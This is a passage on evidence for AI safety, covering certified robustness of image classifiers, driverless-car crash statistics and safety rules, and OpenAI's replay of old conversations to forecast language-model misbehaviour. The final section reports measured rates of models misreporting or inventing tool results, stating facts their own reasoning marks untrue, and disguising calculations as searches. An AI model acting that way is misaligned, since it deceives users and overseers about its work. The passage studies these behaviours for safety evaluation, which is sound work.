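The factor of √2 arises because the gap closes fastest when the top score falls and the second rises by the same amount. Anyone who knows L can compute this certificate from a single run of the network.

A large gap between the scores guarantees little unless L is small. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a gap of 10.2, but the gap vanishes within a distance of 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image. For many ordinary networks, multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound on L, but the bound is usually far too high. If each of 30 layers could stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, the bound would be about 190,000.

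Designers avoid this by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length. Each layer then has a constant of 1, and so does the whole network. Keeping large matrices orthogonal during training used to be slow, which limited most such networks to about 30 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to update them and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest reached 22.4% certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network of this type.

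These certificates are valid only if L is not underestimated. One common method for computing a matrix's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified radius succeeded far more often than that figure should have allowed. LipNeXt uses low-precision arithmetic and approximate matrix updates, with a correction once per pass through the training data. If 32 of the final layers each stretched distances by 0.1%, the certified radius would be about 3% too large.

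### Certifying by majority vote under noise

Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of what happens inside the network. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, whose label for an image x is the one that f most often gives to noisy copies of x. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the first tight guarantee for this method and the following procedure:

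1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label, A.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get label A. Reusing the first copies would bias the count toward A.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit p on the probability that f returns A under noise, using the one-sided Clopper-Pearson method with α = 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

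If a share p of a bell curve lies below a point, Φ⁻¹(p) is that point's distance above the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2 for p = 0.977.

Votes around x can prove something about a different image x + δ because the distributions of the two images' noisy copies overlap. Label A has at least a share p of the noisy copies of x, and the proof gives the smallest share it could have of the noisy copies of x + δ.

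The worst possible f would give label A to points that are common in the first cloud but rare in the second. For Gaussian noise, how much more common a point is in one cloud than in the other depends only on its position along the direction of δ. So the worst f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the side nearer to x. For A to have a share p of the first cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. In the second cloud, whose centre is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖, the share of A is

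> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This probability is above one half if ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p), that is, if the centre of the cloud hasn't crossed the boundary. Any real f gives A at least as much probability as the worst-case f does, so g keeps the label A. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

Smoothing is closely related to the Lipschitz approach, but it gets its Lipschitz bound from the added noise rather than from the network's layers. Brau and colleagues explain that applying Φ⁻¹ to the share of noisy copies that get a given label produces a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, whatever f is.

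### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower confidence limit is then 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993. Applying Φ⁻¹ gives 3.8, and multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of about 1.9. If only 99% of the copies agree, the limit is 0.989 and the radius falls by 40%, to about 1.15.

The 1.9 is the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify when σ is 0.5. Even if f gave the label A to every possible image, so that no change could alter it, they could certify no more than 3.8σ. More copies raise this limit very slowly, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million, all in agreement. Some papers use far fewer. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 10,000, which lowers the limit to 3.2σ. In their original ImageNet results, Cohen and colleagues list a noise level of 0.5 for a certified radius of 2. This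 is probably a misprint, since the largest radius they could certify at that noise level is 1.9.

Adding more noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the image harder to recognise. In the original ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy was 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) eases this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. The certificate stays valid as long as the chosen level is constant within the certified region.

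### What the 99.9% refers to

The certificate in the unanimous example is a worst-case claim, held with 99.9% confidence, that no change to the image smaller than 1.9 alters the label. The confidence level refers to the random noise drawn during certification, so it does not mean that one change in a thousand alters the label. If the limit on p is correct, no change within the radius alters the label, even one chosen by an attacker with unlimited time and full knowledge of the network. The limit is wrong at most 0.1% of the time, and in those cases the claimed radius may be too large.

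Certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set could thus produce up to 50 false certificates on average. Hu and colleagues consider even this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses, and note that reducing it requires more samples. However, lowering α to one in a million with the same 100,000 noisy copies only reduces the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. At that level, a programming error in either kind of certifier seems a bigger worry than an unlucky draw of noise.

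A more practical limitation is that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. A company that certifies g but deploys f alone has no guarantee, because f may be as fragile as before. Computing g exactly would require infinitely many noisy copies of the image, so each prediction in use is another vote over a finite number of copies, with its own small chance of error. With 100 copies per prediction, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier answered in 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also exploit abstention, because a change just inside the certified radius may leave the vote so close that the system usually gives no answer.

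### Accuracy and computing time

| Method on ImageNet | Allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Cost of one certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Euclidean, 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 110 seconds |
| Smoothing (same) | Euclidean, 1 | 57% | 37% | 110 seconds |
| Smoothing (same) | Euclidean, 3 | 44% | 12% | 110 seconds |
| Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | Euclidean, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | one run of the network |
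| Lipschitz network (same) | Euclidean, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | one run of the network |
| Certified training (De Palma), images reduced to 64 × 64 | each pixel value, 1/255 | 28.6% | 14.1% | up to 600 seconds |

At a radius of 1, the best Lipschitz network of 2026 is still 15 percentage points behind what smoothing achieved in 2019. That gap is larger than the uncertainty in the smoothing result, which is about four points either way because Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images. Certified training is hard to compare with the others because it uses a different measure of change and smaller images. The choice of test images can also matter a lot. One of De Palma's networks had a certified accuracy of 5.6% on the first 500 images of the test set, compared with about 14% on the full set.

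Smoothing has improved since 2019. Cohen and colleagues had to train f on noisy images because ordinary classifiers do badly on them. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, to clean each noisy copy before passing it to a ready-made classifier. The proof still holds because it works for any f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. This lets researchers use much stronger networks, such as the one in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly.

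The denoiser makes mistakes, and its output can look unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for the noise patterns that led to the most damaging mistakes and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They reported record certified accuracy on ImageNet and two smaller datasets.

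The main drawback of smoothing is the computing time it takes. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify all 50,000 ImageNet images at more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. It proposes training a second network to predict the result of the vote, then calibrating the predictions once on real votes. This avoids most of the sampling but weakens the guarantee, because such calibration normally assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, whereas Cohen's procedure works for any image.

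### Whether small changes are the real threat

As participants in *Science of Safe AI* objected, real disturbances such as fog don't stay within a small radius. A viewer might hardly notice if every pixel value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph were brightened by 10 levels out of 255, but that change has a Euclidean size of 15, eight times the ceiling in the example with σ = 0.5.

A certificate covers every change within its radius, including those that nobody has thought of, whereas stronger attacks have repeatedly broken uncertified defences that had looked convincing. Brau and colleagues also see small changes as the worst-case version of ordinary noise. An invisible change that flips a label reveals a fault in the classifier, even if such changes rarely occur by chance. The mathematics also applies to changes in things other than pixels. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks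 via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses smoothing to defend against an attacker who alters the labels in the training data.

These are good reasons to develop certificates, but a radius of 1 is not adequate protection for a camera on the road. It protects only against slight changes to the digital image. A sticker on a road sign or a change in the weather can alter the image by more than the radius.

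### Certificates for text

Certificates for text usually measure changes by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, because text has no pixel values to adjust slightly. Brau and colleagues describe a first step by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, who bounded how much an edit can change the output of each layer of a text classifier. With these bounds, a single run of the network can certify that its label will not change under a certain number of edits.

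Even a certificate for two edits would be useful. If a message has 1,000 characters from a 95-character keyboard, a tester could try all 94,000 ways to substitute one character, but there are about 4.4 billion ways to substitute two.

But in text, a small edit can rightly change the answer. If a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot about a dose for "my 15-year-old", deleting the 1 should change the reply. A certificate that the reply stays the same would then prove that the chatbot has a fault. An attacker can also reword a whole question without changing its meaning, which takes far more edits than a certificate is likely to cover. For images, a small enough radius avoids the first problem, because an invisible change never turns a stop sign into something else.

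The Lipschitz approach suits language models poorly because of the same multiplications that make transformers hard to verify. There is no fixed limit on how fast their products can change, just as x² keeps getting steeper as x grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of the image networks above.

Smoothing avoids this difficulty because it treats the model as a black box. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, so one could delete or replace words at random and use the model's most common classification. But each certificate would require thousands of runs of a large model, and random deletions could easily remove the one word that matters, such as the name of the drug.

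## Driverless cars, judged by miles driven and by rules of the road

A driverless car has to cope with fog, stickers on signs and careless drivers, and nobody can list every such situation as a set X for a proof to cover. The usual evidence for its safety is therefore a count of crashes over the miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles are needed to show safety this way.

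In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock treated every mile as a separate test and applied the zero-failure bound. To show at 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one, a fleet has to drive n miles without a death, where

> n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail the test, because it would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none.

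Once there have been deaths, the tester has to estimate a rate, and the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the number of deaths. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

Showing an improvement over human drivers also takes billions of miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over 5 billion miles it would average about 44 deaths, compared with 54 or 55 for human drivers. The margin of error for a one-sided 95% limit is 1.645 · √44, or about 11 deaths, which is barely smaller than the difference between the two averages. Half the time the fleet would have more deaths than its average and fail to show the improvement. To have an 80% chance of showing it, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles.

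Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars do at least as well. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish, before the public started using driverless cars, how often they kill people.

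### Waymo's crash counts

Google's project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company. Its cars had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 4 million miles a week, they cover RAND's 275 million miles in 16 months. These miles come from a service that already carries passengers, so they could not inform the decision to launch it.

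Waymo compares its crashes with a human benchmark, which it calculates from police reports and traffic data for the same cities, excluding freeways. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table covers miles driven up to June 2026. Its crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and its intervals are calculated from those counts.

| Crashes involving | Waymo's crashes | Rate per million miles | 95% interval | Human benchmark |
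|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 |

Waymo uses an exact Poisson method for these intervals. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of seeing k rare events when the average number is m, and the method is otherwise the same as Clopper and Pearson's. Waymo's figures for March also imply 3 serious crashes, in 220.6 million miles. The upper limit is the average at which 3 or fewer crashes would have a probability of 2.5%:

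> e^(−m) · (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6) = 0.025, which gives m = 8.77.

The matching equation for the lower limit gives 0.62. Dividing both limits by 220.6 gives an interval of 0.003 to 0.04 serious crashes per million miles. The human benchmark for those miles was 0.23, so even the upper limit is about a sixth of the benchmark.

To estimate the percentage reduction, Waymo pools its own crashes with the human ones. If both groups had the same crash rate, Waymo's share of the crashes would on average equal its share of the miles. Waymo can therefore convert a Clopper-Pearson interval for its true share of the crashes into an interval for the ratio of the two rates. For the serious crashes up to March, the interval for the reduction is roughly 83% to 99%.

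The count of 3 may still rise, because Waymo adds a serious crash only after it obtains the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 about a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. If that crash is missing from the count, adding it would raise the upper limit for June from 0.03 to 0.04, which is still far below the benchmark.

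The results for single cities need more careful reading. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten such crashes over the same distance, so a count of zero is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer. For Atlanta, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 in the first 5.4 million miles, so a fleet no better than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none.

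### A count by outsiders

Waymo collects its own mileage data and chose how to construct its benchmark, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provided one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. They began with 1,692 reports that operators of driverless cars filed with the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, between July 2021 and December 2024. Merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped any that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a human was driving.

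The main difficulty was that operators had to report trivial scrapes, while people often don't report even serious crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each of the remaining 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo without a human driver.

By this measure, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The judgements were subjective, but counting every "maybe" as a "yes" worked against Waymo. The comparison still relied on Waymo's mileage figures. No other company published adequate mileage figures, so a rate could be calculated only for Waymo.

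In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. An exact confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it, so the result gives no reason to think that Waymo drives worse in Austin. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in the city, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its own benchmark.

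The improvement also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, but the confidence interval for that figure barely includes no difference. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, many of which involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

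### Deaths and a dispute over three crashes

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. It killed a person in one car, which then bumped an empty Waymo, according to Andrew Miller's *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026). In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another driver ran over the rider and fled (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona*, 2025). In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

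Two of these crashes fall within the 271.3 million miles to June 2026. If there were no others, the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That range includes RAND's rate for human drivers, 1.09, and a rate that matches Waymo's driving better, about 2.2, from the data that Teoh and colleagues collected for human drivers. The second rate is higher partly because it counts a fatal crash between two cars once for each car. Waymo may have far fewer fatal crashes than human drivers or slightly more, and the company says it hasn't driven enough miles to report deaths separately.

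None of the three accounts describes a Waymo starting the crash. If its cars have caused no deaths, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly RAND's target. But that comparison would favor Waymo unfairly, because the human figure of 1.09 includes every death on the road, whoever caused it. A fair human benchmark would include only deaths that the driver in question had caused, so it would be lower, and Waymo would need more miles to beat it.

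Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is decent evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but the study can't reveal new kinds of deaths that only a driverless car would cause.

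In 2026, a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of crashes involving a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. News outlets repeated the figure while the city was debating driverless taxis. Andrew Miller objected that the crash at the red light made up a third of the evidence, so the comparison was based on three Waymo crashes. Without that crash, the ratio would be 1. The exact confidence interval for a count of three gives a range of 0.3 to 4.4 for the ratio, before allowing for differences between New York and the cities where Waymo drives.

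Dropping that crash would not be fair either, because the benchmark includes crashes in which human drivers were hit while waiting at red lights. Three crashes can't settle a comparison this close. They are enough for Waymo's own comparison only because its benchmark implies about 50 serious crashes.

In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answered "We don't know". That is still right for deaths, but there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars do better than the average driver on injuries in the cities where Waymo operates.

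### Benchmarks, new software and new cities

How much better driverless cars do than human drivers depends on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo multiplies police figures by about 1.5 because people fail to report roughly a third of injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

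Both choices are defensible, and both comparisons favour Waymo. But the company reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues report about 76% fewer. The intervals around such figures account only for chance variation in the crash counts. They leave out uncertainty about the correction for unreported crashes, which uses a national estimate that may not fit a particular city.

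Critics can also make Waymo look worse by confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, police in the United States reported 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's figures count its own crashed vehicles, so the comparable human rate is 3.3. If the rate of 1.9 were used instead, a fleet that drove exactly as safely as the average human would look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

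Another objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that its cars replace the average driver, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years. That comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for whether the drivers were drunk or distracted. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate, and add that beating human drivers does not by itself make a car "safe".

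Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that the IIHS researchers analysed, nobody was in the Waymo. Waymo replies, convincingly, that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by 82%, as much as crashes with an injury.

Software updates pose a harder problem. Waymo pools miles from many versions, so its crash rate partly reflects software that is no longer in use. The company argues that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse, that recent versions account for most of the miles, and that it reviews each version before release. These arguments are reasonable, but a new version that was twice as dangerous could drive for months before the increase in deaths or serious injuries became detectable. At Waymo's average rate, the whole fleet has one serious crash in about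 90 million miles, or roughly every five months.

Some researchers think that test miles should be added to the evidence a company already has. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message about RAND's analysis posted to a system-safety mailing list, points out that nobody would build a car without taking precautions, so testing never starts from complete ignorance. Suppose an engineer gives a new version a 90% chance of being ten times as safe as human drivers and a 10% chance of being only as safe. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is only as safe as human drivers falls from 10% to 4%. As with the pharmacy's chatbot, the result depends heavily on the starting odds, which the message acknowledges.

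Results from one set of cities may not hold in new ones because of distribution shift. Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom Waymo quotes, says that consistent results across locations strengthen the conclusions. That is true for similar places, but none of the five cities gets much snow, so their results provide hardly any evidence about driving in a Minneapolis winter. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the results as encouraging "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal data before a large expansion.

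### Stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because the cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. American drivers must normally wait while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin had reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo said it had updated the software. A month after the recall, the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

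The cars hit no children, so none of the crash rates reflect these violations. Even if one such pass in a thousand injured a child, 19 passes would add only 0.02 expected injuries to a total of about 183 crashes. The average crash rate would stay low while the cars kept making the same dangerous mistake.

To measure this fault, we would have to count the stopped school buses that the cars meet and the ones they pass. The total number of miles driven doesn't provide either count. A chatbot that always gives a dangerous answer to one question in a thousand has the same kind of fault. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a fault in shared software is present in every car in the fleet, but a company that finds a fix that works can install it in every car within days.

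### Rules that limit blame

A rule such as "always wait for a stopped school bus" is a specification, and in principle one could prove that a car's planning software obeys it. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua describe in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. In plain words, a car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on its right of way or drive too fast where visibility is limited, and it should avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

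The rule about the car in front is a formula for the smallest safe gap:

> d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max).

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula covers the worst case within certain limits, in which the front car suddenly brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

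Suppose both cars are driving at 15 metres per second, or 34 miles per hour. Let ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 7.9 metres while responding and 34.0 metres while braking. The front car stops in 14.1 metres. The safe gap is therefore 27.8 metres, or a little under two seconds of driving at that speed.

The car can carry on while the gap is safe. Once the gap shrinks to the limit, the car must brake as the rule prescribes, and the formula ensures that it stops in time. As in the closed-loop proofs for aircraft, it is enough to prove that each step from a safe state leads to another safe state. Mobileye claims that a car that follows all the rules will never cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every road user followed them.

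The claim depends on the assumptions, starting with the numbers in the formula. If the front car hits a parked truck and stops almost instantly, the 14.1 metres disappear and the rear car needs a gap of 41.9 metres. If we assumed that this could happen at any moment, the car would leave such long gaps that other drivers would keep cutting in. Mobileye wanted regulators to help choose the numbers, because the choice involves a compromise between safety and traffic flow.

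Even if every assumption holds, a car that never causes a crash can still be in one. Under RSS, a Waymo waiting at a red light would hardly be at fault if a speeding driver hit the cars in the queue. A company could keep a promise never to cause a crash while people still died in crashes involving its cars. Crash statistics include those deaths, and they would also show whether the cars brake so abruptly that other drivers hit them more often.

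RSS would also not have solved the school-bus problem by itself. Its rule about limited visibility should make a car slow down enough to stop for a child who steps out from behind a bus at a foreseeable speed. It does not make the car wait while the bus's lights are flashing, so somebody would have to add that rule.

Mobileye offered RSS partly as an alternative to counting miles. Its researchers put the death rate for human driving at about one per million hours and argued that society would expect driverless cars to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles. The company would have to repeat that driving after every change to its planning software, because other drivers react to what the car does and old recordings wouldn't show how they would react to the new version.

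The argument is sound for a target that strict, but Waymo has driven enough miles to show that its cars meet the lower target of beating human drivers on injuries. RSS still needs statistics, because its formula assumes that the car has correct positions and speeds for everything around it. Mobileye proposed to test the sensors statistically, using independent systems to reduce the miles needed. If cameras and radar each make a dangerous error once in 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain or an oddly shaped vehicle could cause both to fail at once, in which case the errors are not independent and the two rates can't simply be multiplied.

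RSS has had some influence on standards. In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users, such as how hard they might brake. The standard does not require RSS or set values for these assumptions. Mobileye still uses RSS in its driving systems, but RSS has not replaced crash rates as public evidence of safety.

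### Proving a probability instead

In *Towards Provable Probabilistic Safety for Scalable Embodied AI Systems* (2025), Linxuan He, Qing-Shan Jia and colleagues argue that it is impractical to prove an embodied system (one that acts in the physical world, such as a car or robot) safe in every situation, and that ordinary testing gives no guarantee. They propose instead setting a limit on the overall probability of failure, proving that the system stays below it, and tightening the limit as the system improves.

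To prove such a limit without billions of miles, testers can simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards. The method is called importance sampling:

> failure rate = average of (1 for a crash, 0 otherwise) · p/q,

where p is the probability of a situation on the road and q its probability in the simulator. If the simulator makes reckless cut-ins a thousand times as common, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Shuo Feng, one of the proposal's authors, and colleagues reported in 2023 that a related method sped up the testing of driverless cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. At a factor of 1,000, RAND's 275 million miles would shrink to 275,000 simulated ones.

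The resulting bound is only as reliable as the simulator. Simulated cars and pedestrians have to behave like real ones, and p has to be right for events so rare that few people have measured them. If nobody thought to include a stopped school bus, the simulated failure rate for that situation would be zero.

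## Estimating how often a language model misbehaves

The developer of a chatbot has records of real conversations with its previous model, so it doesn't have to invent users to test a new one. OpenAI replays such conversations with a new model before release and calls the method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

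### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and delete everything that came after each one.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each listed kind, let a grader (another language model with fixed instructions) flag the replies that show it. The flagged share is the forecast.
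5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Handwritten tests and prompts chosen for their difficulty can't give a failure rate for ordinary use, because nobody knows how often users send anything like them. Replayed conversations come close to the true input distribution but don't match it completely, because the researchers left out business customers, temporary chats, software that calls the model directly and any conversation with an attached file. The researchers also simulated only one reply per conversation, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.

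In the main test, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. The table shows the rates per 100,000 replies for six of them.

| Kind of misbehaviour | Rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
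| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error as a ratio, so forecasting 10 when the truth is 15 and forecasting 15 when the truth is 10 are both errors of 1.5 times. The median error over several releases was 1.5 times, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was 21 times and concerned calculator hacking, in which the model does calculations with its web browser while presenting this as a search.

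Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain that miss. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three flagged replies in the roughly 200,000 conversations replayed. A count of three gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the actual rate was eight times the upper limit. The interval accounts for chance in which conversations the team drew, but not for differences between the simulation and the real product.

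To find the cause of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the simulated rates were far off for the worst categories. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed too much from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Without that problem, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked had less effect than one might expect, though all these releases were fairly similar products.

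### Predictions registered in advance

A forecast is more convincing if the forecaster cannot change it after seeing the results. The team registered its predictions on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. The team then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before any of its members looked at the results. The April forecasts were therefore blind, but OpenAI had not finished them when it decided to release the model.

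The team had predicted that simulation would beat the simplest possible forecast, that every rate stays as it was for the previous model. To compare the two, it scored each forecast p against the k flagged replies among n real ones:

> score = −[k · ln p + (n − k) · ln(1 − p)] / n.

A lower score is better, and means the actual count would have been less surprising if the forecast were true. Simulation had the lower score for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse, so the data did not support the prediction (p = 0.66). Three of the more common kinds account for most of the difference in the total. Simulation scored much better on tool results, but worse on untrue facts and calculator hacking. Because so few kinds decided the outcome, the test does not prove that simulation is worse either.

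Williams and colleagues point out that a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat when rates change little. Among the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation gave the closer forecast for eight. That is encouraging, but a developer does not know before release which rates will change. Simulation is more useful as a warning that a rate will change. For example, it correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results three times as often as its predecessor.

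Simulation also did better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Across three releases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the existing test did so in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation's lead was smaller, with 20 correct predictions against 16.

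### The floor at one in 200,000

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. This limit fits the size of the samples, since a failure at that rate appears only once, on average, in 200,000 replies. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen more than 12,500 times a day.

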